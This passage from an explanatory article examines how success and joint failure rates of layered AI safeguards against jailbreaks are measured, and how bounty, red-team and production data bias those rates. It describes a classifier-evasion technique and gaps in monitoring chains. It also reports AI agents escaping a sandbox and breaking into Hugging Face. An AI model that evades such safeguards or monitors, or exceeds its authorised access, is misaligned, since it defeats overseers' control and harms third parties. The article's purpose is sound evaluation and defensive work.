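Alotaibi and Ahmed's 74% is the share of searches that succeeded, and each search tried hundreds of candidates. Other evaluations use single requests, people or time as the denominator, which can give very different numbers for the same safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are based on success rates that aren't comparable.

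In a hypothetical campaign, 50 participants spend 1,000 hours making 20,000 attempts at 10 harmful goals. Twenty attempts get past every layer. All twenty come from two participants, who achieve three of the goals.

| Denominator | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.1% succeed |
| Harmful goal | 30% achieved at least once |
| Participant | 4% succeed at least once |
| Hour | One success per 50 hours |

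The rate per attempt would halve if participants sent another 20,000 requests that all failed, even though the stack would be no safer. The rate per goal can only rise as the campaign goes on, so it should be reported with the attack budget. The rate per participant depends on who takes part. The hourly rate depends on how fast participants work, so it is a poor way to compare people with automated attackers, but it is still the closest of the four to what an attack would cost.

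A low rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This also assumes that every goal is equally easy. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows the chance of success, θ, to vary between harmful queries according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of queries on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is then

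$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - E\left[(1-\theta)^N\right] = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. An evaluator can estimate α and β from a few attempts on each query and then forecast the result of many. The forecast depends heavily on how unequal the queries are, even when the average rate per attempt is 0.1% in every case:

| How the chance of success varies between goals | 1,000 attempts per goal | 10,000 attempts per goal |
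|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 999 | 50% | 91% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 99.9 | 21% | 37% |
| 10% for one goal in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator needs repeated attempts on the same goals to distinguish these cases. Real attempts aren't independent either. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict when the same prompt is resent, while an attacker who learns from each block may do better on the next try.

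The denominator also changes how strongly two layers appear to fail together. Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of attempts on every goal:

| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved past one layer | Goals achieved past both in separate attacks | Assembled stack, independent misses | Assembled stack, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% | 63% |
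| 10,000 | About 100% | About 100% | 63% | About 100% |

After 100 attempts per goal, a developer who attacked two independent layers separately would predict that the stack fails on 40% of goals, when it actually fails on 1%. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's current results, so developers can't correct such predictions by always adjusting them the same way. After 10,000 attempts per goal, each layer alone fails on practically every goal, so the overlap between the goals they fail on no longer shows whether their misses are related.

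Alotaibi and Ahmed's 95% interval for the six-layer stack, 51% to 62%, treats their 300 attempts as independent, although they cover only 100 goals, three times each. If repeated attacks on the same goal are as correlated for the stack as for the undefended model (0.62), the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.62, or 2.24. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 134 independent ones, and the interval for harmful goals of this kind widens to about 49% to 66%. More runs on the same goals would narrow it only slightly, so developers would get a more precise rate by using extra attempts on new goals.

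## How selection distorts production and red-team data

Selection affects both production traffic and red-team data before anyone counts a joint miss. Some selection effects raise the measured rate, some lower it, and for a few the direction is unknown. Collecting more attempts narrows the interval around the rate, but it can't correct for who made the attempts or which ones were logged.

### What people do after a block

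Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmful request, and the stack lets 100 through. Of the 900 people it blocks, 850 give up. The other 50 each make ten more attempts and succeed on the last.

| | Attempts | Passes | Pass rate per attempt | People who have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First requests | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Retries | 500 | 50 | 10% | |
| Total | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 15% |

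Retries left the rate per attempt unchanged, but 50% more people got what they wanted than if nobody had retried. The 15% rate per person also depends on how easily people gave up. If the 850 people who failed had kept trying, it could have been anywhere from 15% to 100%.

Bans also change the log. If the service closes an account after five blocked requests, the 50 persistent people reach that limit before they succeed. The log then shows 100 passes in 1,200 attempts, which is 8.3% per attempt and 10% per person. These lower rates are accurate if the banned people stop trying. If they open a new account after each ban, each of them succeeds on a third account, and the log shows 150 passes from 1,100 accounts, or 13.6% per account. If they open a new account for every retry, the rate per account falls to 10%, because each persistent person now appears as eleven accounts.

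Bans also affect later measurements by removing the most persistent attackers from the following month's traffic. The joint pass-through rate may then fall even if the safeguards are no more effective. A developer who changed a classifier that month could wrongly attribute the drop to the change.

### Outcomes that a block hides

Criminal courts have a similar problem with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Jailed defendants can do neither, so the data include outcomes only for those a judge released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem *selective labels* in 2017. Blocking a request likewise prevents us from observing the later layers' verdicts and what the person would have done with an answer.

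De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when decisions determine which cases are labelled, even if the data include everything that influenced those decisions. These corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if judges detain everyone of a certain kind, there are no labelled cases of that kind to reweight.

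*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of a label. A judge may break the first condition by reacting to something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. A classifier comes closer to meeting that condition because the developer can log everything it reads. But a classifier with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition because it blocks every request that scores above the threshold, so those requests have no chance of a label.

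People also change their requests in response to safeguards. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept, while the population reacts to the published decision rule. Such reactions limit what a developer can learn from logged scores. Suppose 100 harmful requests passed last month, and a stricter threshold would have blocked 40 of them. If users reword ten of those 40 and get them through, 70 will pass instead of the 60 expected from the log.

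### Attackers and customers missing from the log

A capable attacker may practise elsewhere, for example on an open-weight model on a private computer. Suppose ten people each test 200 prompts this way and send only the one that works to the production stack. If all ten prompts also work there, the log contains ten passes and none of the 1,990 failures. The developer can't tell how much effort the attacks took, and will probably not find the passes either, because no layer flagged them. Practice elsewhere therefore tends to make the measured joint failure rate too low.

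Customers with restricted logging can bias the measured joint failure rate in either direction. A bank that gives access only to its own staff may send few harmful requests, while an app built on the model may have thousands of anonymous users. If customers with restricted logging send 30% of all harmful requests, and the joint failure rate in the visible traffic is 5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%.

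Visible customers don't all have the same safeguards. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that adjusts the safeguards on some of its models for approved security workers, with three tiers of access. If an approved tester's request to write an exploit succeeds, the safeguard stack may be working as intended, and counting the request as a miss would then overstate the joint failure rate. The developer should record the access tier with each request and calculate a separate rate for each tier.

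### What a bounty pays for

Bug bounties have filters of their own, and their published terms reveal many of them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably draw forbidden answers to many different questions. Applicants who are accepted join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The terms, from March 2026, are likely to affect the data in several ways:

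| Term | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic chooses among applicants | Unknown: leaves out many beginners, but also criminals and anyone unwilling to sign |
| Participants receive the harmful questions | Raises success on those questions, and gives little evidence about other subjects |
| Access to the model is free | Lowers the rate per attempt by making failures cheap, but raises the rate per person |
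| Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | Lowers reported success, because methods that work on one question may go unreported |
| Only new methods earn a reward | Lowers the number of people who appear able to get through |

OpenAI's rules create different gaps. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and problems that are widely known or easy to find. It accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five wouldn't qualify, but someone who made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

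Duplicate reports are evidence of how easily people find a weakness, but bounty records often leave them out. Anthropic's separate bounty for software vulnerabilities pays only for the first of several duplicate reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's programmes, analyses bugs after the company has removed duplicates. Removing them makes sense for a company that wants to know what to fix, but it makes a bug found by thirty people look the same as a bug found by one. The records also leave out failed attempts.

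Invitations can leave out the people most likely to succeed. For one of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that the participants had not, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Fear of breaking a company's rules may keep others away. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that developers' policies often leave outside researchers unsure which tests are allowed. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard legal commitment, which each programme can choose to adopt, to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. HackerOne suggests that researchers may favour programmes that adopt it. A difference between two companies' results could therefore partly reflect who was willing to test their systems.

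Even one company's campaigns are hard to compare because their terms change. Before the campaigns on its last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also counts only attempts by users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This rule is meant to exclude people who use the free access for ordinary work, but it would also exclude an attacker whom the classifiers rarely catch. The rule makes the paper's own measure, serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, more conservative, because counting fewer attempts raises the rate.

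The same filter would bias a miss rate in the opposite direction. Suppose ten attackers each make 1,000 harmful attempts, and the stack refuses half the attempts from eight of them but only 2% from the other two. The true miss rate is 59.6%. If the filter removes the two most successful attackers, the measured miss rate is 50%.

### Stopping after a win

A participant who wins a reward has less reason to continue, especially if there is only one prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the program's questions, with smaller awards possible for partial success.

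Participants' decisions about when to stop can bias the measured success rate upward or downward, depending on how the developer calculates it. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each participant continues until the first success. Averaging the participants' individual success rates gives about 4.7%, because those who succeed early have very high rates. Someone who succeeds on the second attempt, for example, has a rate of 50%. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives about 1%, the true rate.

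That second method fails if participants differ in skill. Suppose half of them succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 1%. The skilled participants stop after 10 attempts on average and the others after 100, so there are two successes for every 110 attempts. The pooled rate is 1.8%, well below the participants' average success rate of 5.5%, because the most dangerous participants contribute the fewest attempts.

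A developer can avoid both errors by giving all participants the same number of attempts and paying them to use every one. Alternatively, it can report the share of participants who have succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, which doesn't depend on what they do after their first success.

### Why successful submissions can't give a correlation

Many bounty files contain only submissions that passed the whole stack. Every layer missed every one of these requests, so each layer's miss indicator is always 1. With 50 such submissions and two layers, the separate miss rates and the joint rate are all 100%, and the formula for phi gives

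$$\varphi = \frac{1 - 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1 \times 0 \times 1 \times 0}} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The odds ratio is undefined too. The coupling ratio is more misleading because it equals 1/(1 × 1) = 1, which normally indicates independence. Any file that contains only successes gives this result, whatever the relationship between the layers.

Knowing the number of failed attempts helps with the joint rate but not with the correlation. If the 50 successes came from 1,000 attempts, the joint rate is 5%, but phi could still be almost anything:

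| Attempts each layer misses | Attempts both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 224 | 50 | 0 |
| 525 | 50 | −0.90 |

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs every layer's verdict on the failed attempts as well.

### Attackers who don't fear a ban

Testers whose accounts stay open can keep trying much longer than most real users. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to get through, while a user who is banned after 20 has an 18% chance. Exempting testers from bans therefore raises the success rate per person. It may lower the rate per attempt, because testers who can't be banned are freer to make crude attempts that the layers easily catch.

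Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that enforcing the bans would make the results more erratic, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. They propose keeping the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

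In the example, an attacker would need about 5.5 accounts on average, and so would be banned about 4.5 times before succeeding. If replacing an account takes ten hours, bans add about 45 hours to the attack. This method depends on a realistic estimate of the replacement time. Some ways of getting an account are illegal to test, so Clymer and colleagues would rely partly on expert judgement.

They also want the testers to be more competent on average than the novices their safety case covers, so that the evaluation overstates the risk from novices. This precaution doesn't apply to expert attackers, whom their example leaves out.

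### Attacks on one visible layer

Sometimes testers get feedback from only one layer. A developer may be testing a new classifier in isolation, or the other layers may log their results without showing them to testers. Suppose testers revise their prompts until layer A misses 90% of them. Layer B, which gives them no feedback, misses 10% of the same prompts, independently of A. The joint failure rate is 9%, and B seems to be an excellent backup.

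But B's 10% miss rate comes from people who weren't trying to defeat it. If attackers also learn when B blocks them, and B's miss rate rises to 50% while A's stays at 90%, the joint miss rate becomes 45%. Data from attacks on one visible layer therefore tend to overstate the strength of the hidden layers and understate the joint miss rate against an attacker who gets feedback from every layer.

The opposite error is also possible. An attacker who targets only A may get past it less often once B is visible, because wording that gets past B may be easier for A to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat a layer's strength and the overlap between layers as specific to the combination of stack, attacker and protected model. They cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which attackers defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

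Red-team data should record what testers could see after each attempt, including whether the response revealed which layer had blocked them. Tests come closest to production when testers attack the full stack and see the same messages as ordinary users.

### Patches and time-stamped versions

Developers use successful attacks to improve their safeguards, which makes the attacks less useful as test data. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues adds new jailbreaks to its training data and updates the models every 24 hours. If 20 attacks succeed in January and the developer trains the classifiers on all 20, rerunning them in February may give a joint pass-through rate of zero. That would show that the training worked on those 20 attacks, but not how often new attacks will succeed. January's rate may also be wrong for February, and is probably too high if the training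 also helps stop related attacks.

Holding back data for testing helps only if the attacks in it differ from those in the training data. One person's prompts often resemble one another, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. One test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers.

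A programme can keep the same name while its target changes. Anthropic gives bounty participants access to whatever model and classifiers currently protect its most advanced model. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its private biology bounty would cover only GPT-5.6 after 27 July, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A change in the number of successes that summer could reflect the new model, the larger reward or both.

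Each attempt needs a time stamp and an identifier for the exact stack, including its thresholds. The developer can then separate results by version, but each version may have very little data. Twelve successes across six versions average two per version, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Pooling the versions gives a narrower interval, but the estimate is then an average across versions rather than the rate for any stack that was deployed.

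### Logging attempts and linking them to people

Logging every attempt solves the problem of files that contain only successes, if the log includes each layer's verdict. This is easier for a red team than for production traffic, because participants work on the developer's own system and know that it records them. Some of their messages will still be harmless tests or ordinary questions, so the developer has to label the attempts. The log also misses work done on other models unless participants report it. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when a novice attacker could afford them, which could reveal some methods that nobody submits.

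Bounties can also link attempts to people, which lets the developer check whether a few participants account for most of the joint misses. Anthropic, for example, requires participants to create their accounts with an email address tied to their HackerOne profile.

The link between accounts and people is much weaker in production, where people can use several accounts or share one. Splitting one person across accounts usually makes the success rate per account lower than the rate per person, as in the earlier example, while treating several people as one has the opposite effect. Stronger identity checks would reduce both errors but would also change who uses the service.

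### Randomly assigning stacks to participants

Random assignment can separate the effect of a layer from the effect of who chose to attack it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses a similar idea for selective labels, pointing out that a case without a label under one decision-maker might have received one under another. If cases are randomly assigned to judges, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases provide outcomes that the strict judges' decisions would have hidden.

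A red-team programme could assign some participants to layer A alone and others to A and B together. It should assign people rather than individual attempts, because someone who discovers a weakness in one setup will use it on the other. Suppose 20 of 50 participants get past A alone, and 15 of another 50 get past both. Layer B seems to reduce success by 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 29 points to an increase of about 9. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from a reduction of about 4 points to one of about 16, but few programmes are likely to find 1,000 skilled participants.

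The comparison also applies only to the kind of people who took part. Randomization makes the two groups similar to each other, but both may still differ from real attackers.

In production, a developer can't responsibly remove a safeguard from random users to see what harm gets through. Comparing customers who already have different safeguards is no substitute for random assignment. Members of Anthropic's cyber programme apply for their tier, so a higher pass rate in one tier could come from different safeguards or from different requests.

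### Reweighting red-team data towards production

If red-team data contain the right kinds of requests in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct the proportions. Let $q_k$ be the share of harmful production requests of type $k$, and $\hat P_k$ the joint pass-through rate for that type in the red-team data. The reweighted estimate is

$$\hat P = \sum_k q_k \hat P_k$$

Equivalently, each red-team attempt gets a weight equal to its type's share in production divided by its share in the red-team data. Here is an invented example with 10,000 red-team attempts:

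| Type of request | Share of red-team data | Share of harmful production requests | Joint pass-through rate in red-team data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% | 90% | 1% | 18 |
| Disguise in a single message | 80% | 8% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Prompt from an automated search | 15% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Request split across accounts | 0% | 2% | No data | Undefined |

The red-team data have a joint pass-through rate of 11%. After reweighting to match production, the two attack types that appear in both sources contribute 1.7 percentage points to the production rate. The red team never split a request across accounts, so the pass-through rate for that type could be anything from 0% to 100%. That adds between 0 and 2 percentage points, so the estimate for production is between 1.7% and 3.7%.

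Automated searches create the opposite problem because production has no comparable requests, so all 1,500 red-team attempts of this type get a weight of zero. That may be right for estimating last month's misuse, but it discards the evidence that this attack would get through 20% of the time if it arrived next month. No weights based on last month's traffic can show how common the attack will become.

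A type of harmful request may occur in production even if its estimated share is zero. A developer estimates these shares from the harmful requests it has found, and requests that pass every layer are the hardest to find. Reweighting by these shares then gives too little weight to the types with the highest joint miss rates, which makes the estimate of the overall joint miss rate too low.

Even where the types match, reweighting reduces precision. The red team made 10,000 attempts, but the 500 plain requests have such large weights that the effective sample size is only about 590. The method also assumes that requests of the same type are equally likely to pass in both sources. A red-teamer who knows the target questions may write plain requests that differ from an ordinary user's in wording, language or subject. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible, but more of them appear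 in only one source.

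## What developers and outside testers publish

People outside a company can't apply these corrections because they have only the figures that the company or an outside tester publishes. Those figures count different things, such as refused requests, successful attack methods, dollars spent and alerts raised, and few of them are joint failure rates.

### Four classifier systems under attack

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, compares four systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest has one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second replaces both with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt. The third first screens all traffic with a smaller exchange classifier. The fourth, which is the production version, screens traffic with a probe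 instead, and the final score for escalated exchanges combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

For each system, red-teamers looked for a method of getting answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high on a rubric as an answer from a model without safeguards.

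| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

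These are exact intervals for the counts, but they treat queries as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The production version has the lowest rate, but its interval includes the rates of all three other systems. If it were no better than the oldest system, there would still be a 15% chance that it accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities red-teamers found across those two systems. The systems also protected different Claude models, so the models' own refusals varied along with the classifiers.

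A method counts as one vulnerability only if it produced at least six harmful answers. Testers could therefore record a single vulnerability in a campaign where many requests got past every layer, so the rate per query isn't a joint pass-through rate.

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The rate of one vulnerability per 1,736 hours includes the time of everyone who failed, while the 30-hour figure does not.

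In the oldest system, two layers failed together under attack. The input classifier checked only the prompt, and the output classifier checked only the response. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text and had the model disguise its answer, so neither classifier detected the harm. The exchange classifier had a lower vulnerability rate, which suggests that one layer that checks the whole exchange may protect better than two that each check part of it. But that rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

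Anthropic's researchers found that infrastructure bugs can also act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. A test that scores saved text with each classifier separately would miss these failures.

### Why refusals don't measure misses

The production version flagged 0.05% of production requests, or 500 per million, and red-teamers found about 5 vulnerabilities per million queries. The flag rate is about 100 times the vulnerability rate, but this ratio doesn't compare joint misses. The flag rate covers all user requests that the classifiers would stop, rightly or wrongly, while the vulnerability rate counts the methods that got through per million queries from people trying to break the system. Neither rate includes harmful production requests that got through.

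Suppose two services each receive 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each refuses 5,000. The first stops 950 of the harmful requests, and the second stops none of them. Both have a refusal rate of 0.05%, but their joint pass-through rates are 5% and 100%.

Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper it summarizes, 0.05% is the share of all production queries that were refused, so some of the refusals may be correct. In the first of the two invented services, 19% of the refusals are correct.

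The same summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% refusal rate that Anthropic had reported for its original classifiers. The drop is about a third if measured from the 0.073% in the table, which comes from a later implementation of the same design. The second and third systems refused fewer requests than the production version.

### Whether the probe and the classifier err differently

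Anthropic's researchers looked for evidence that the two parts of the production version make different mistakes. They ran the probe and two separate classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, on roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each component's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then calculated each pair's *Spearman rank correlation*, which measures how similarly two components rank the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers.

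Combining scores gave a similar result. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's reduced attack success well below the rate with either alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals the classifiers don't. This is plausible because the probe reads the protected model's internal activations, while the classifiers read text.

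Neither result is a joint miss rate. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, so a correlation across all 7,000 exchanges mostly reflects attacks that the probe caught. Two components could rank those caught attacks very differently and still miss the same hard cases.

Averaging the layers' scores also differs from letting either layer block on its own. Suppose any score above zero counts as harmful and triggers a block. If the probe gives an exchange 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the production weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier produce a combined score of −0.6. The exchange gets through, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

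There are two more reasons for caution. The probe was trained on labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers, so it may repeat some of that classifier's mistakes. The attacks were also a fixed set, so nobody was adapting them to the probe and the classifier together.

Google DeepMind has published a similar design. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares the two companies' papers and notes that DeepMind's system looks for cyberattack requests and monitors only inputs. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind tested. Combining the methods would help less if the same jailbreaks succeed against all of them.

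### A joint rate from the first classifiers

Anthropic's older results are closer to what a developer needs. Anthropic reports that, in a test of its original classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The 4.4% is a joint pass-through rate for that set of attacks. Dividing it by 86% gives the classifiers' conditional miss rate on attacks that got past the model, which is about 5%.

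This still doesn't give the correlation, because nothing shows how the classifiers would have judged the 14% of attacks that the model resisted. Their miss rate on all the attacks could be anywhere from 4.4% to 18.4%, which puts phi between 0.09 and −0.85. Knowing the exact miss rate would be enough to calculate phi.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies choose their own measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the same attacks against several companies' models. The test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 composed by experts.

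An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
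| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For each of the stronger models, the zero results from random and expert-composed attacks need separate limits. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of random combinations are universal jailbreaks against that model, as are at most about 0.6% of combinations that these experts would compose in the same way. Pooling all 1,500 attacks gives a limit of 0.2%, but only for a mixture of two thirds random and one third expert-composed attacks, which no real attacker draws from.

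The results for the weaker models show why the distribution of attacks matters. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, experts' attacks were universal jailbreaks about 26 times as often as random attacks were. Even the 0.3% limit for random attacks allows up to 300,000 successes among 100 million combinations, if each combination is equally likely to be drawn.

The limits also apply to attack methods rather than requests. An attack that succeeded on 70% of the requests in every area would not count as universal, so a model could let many harmful requests through and still score zero. The limits don't cover adaptive attackers, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack to its responses. They plan to add these in later versions.

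FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5. For the two stronger models it gives a lower bound of more than $14,000, but notes that this doesn't certify them as secure. The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on the safeguards. Another thousand random attacks without a success would have raised it with the same safeguards in place.

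Random and expert-composed attacks tended to succeed most often in the same areas against the two weaker models. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and area. Random testing may therefore identify a stack's weak areas well but give a poor estimate of how often a skilled attacker gets through.

Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, comparing them to the engines of a plane that can land safely if one fails. They found that some stacks resist the attacks they tested much better than others, but because they tested whole systems, they can't tell whether independence between the filters is the reason.

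### Testers who keep going until they succeed

The UK AI Security Institute's red team has had more time and closer cooperation with developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies reports that the team found universal jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, although new safeguards have made them much harder to find. The team worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers.

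This 100% is the share of tested systems in which testers found a joint failure. It is strong evidence that capable people with enough time could find one in each of those systems, but it doesn't show what share of their attempts succeeded, and it would stay at 100% if every jailbreak took ten times as long to find. It would be useful to also report how many hours experts needed to jailbreak each system.

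Developers' records may omit some jailbreaks that outside researchers find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them to the companies. A count of known jailbreaks therefore depends partly on how easy they are to report.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biological misuse. A passage from the GPT-5 system card, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes the first tier as a fast classifier that decides whether content relates to biology. Only flagged content goes to the second tier, which is slower and costs more to run.

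In a chain like this, unlike in a stack, harmful content is caught only if both tiers flag it. Suppose the first tier has a recall of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of all harmful content, and the second has a recall of 90% on the same content. The chain then catches between 85% and 90%, depending on how much the tiers' misses overlap. It reaches 90% if the second tier also misses everything that the first one misses. If the second tier's 90% was instead measured only on harmful content that the first tier flagged, the chain catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

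Either way, the result describes the two tiers as one layer. To get a joint pass-through rate, OpenAI would also need to know how often the model itself answers content the chain misses.

A model's own resistance to jailbreaks can change with each release. OpenAI reports in its November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance.

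### Four layers of monitoring in a chain

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own AI agents for deceiving people or acting without authorisation. It does not look for harmful requests from users. OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July in which agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

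NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the four layers. Probes screen the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

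This is another chain, in which each stage mostly receives only what the previous one passed on. If each of four stages detects 95% of the real problems it receives, about 81% reach a human. Four independent layers that each checked every case and detected 95% of the problems would together miss about one problem in 160,000.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company contains its agents with sandboxes that limit what a model can do, virtual machines around the sandboxes, and network barriers that cut off the internet. An agent has to get past several barriers to reach the internet, so the probability of joint failure matters. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers, which tests the whole arrangement rather than one barrier at a time.

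To help estimate how many problems the probes miss, OpenAI sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. The company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Each problem found in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged activity, so if the reviewer found 8, the estimate would be 160 missed problems. If it found none, the probes could still have missed up to about 58, or about 118 if the reviewer recognises only half of the problems it sees.

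The sample doesn't cover OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs or its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Both skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. The reviewer's verdicts are more complete there, but calculating how much its misses overlap with the probes' would require also running the probes in shadow mode.

### What the incident replay can show

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has been published. In September, the monitors caught a real escape within 15 minutes.

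These results are encouraging, but they give little information about the miss rate. OpenAI knew about the July incident independently of the new monitors, so it is a fair test case, but only one. Even a system that misses 95% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching a single one. The September case isn't a second test if OpenAI knows about it because the monitors caught it. The misbehaviour monitors also weren't running on the evaluation where the July incident began, and a miss rate calculated only from monitored activity would leave out that kind of failure.

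Employee reports offer another check. In March 2026, OpenAI described an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents that reviewed sessions after they had ended. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. A capture-recapture estimate from this overlap would put the number of missed cases at zero, but that could be too low because employees tend to report cases that are easy to notice, and those may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

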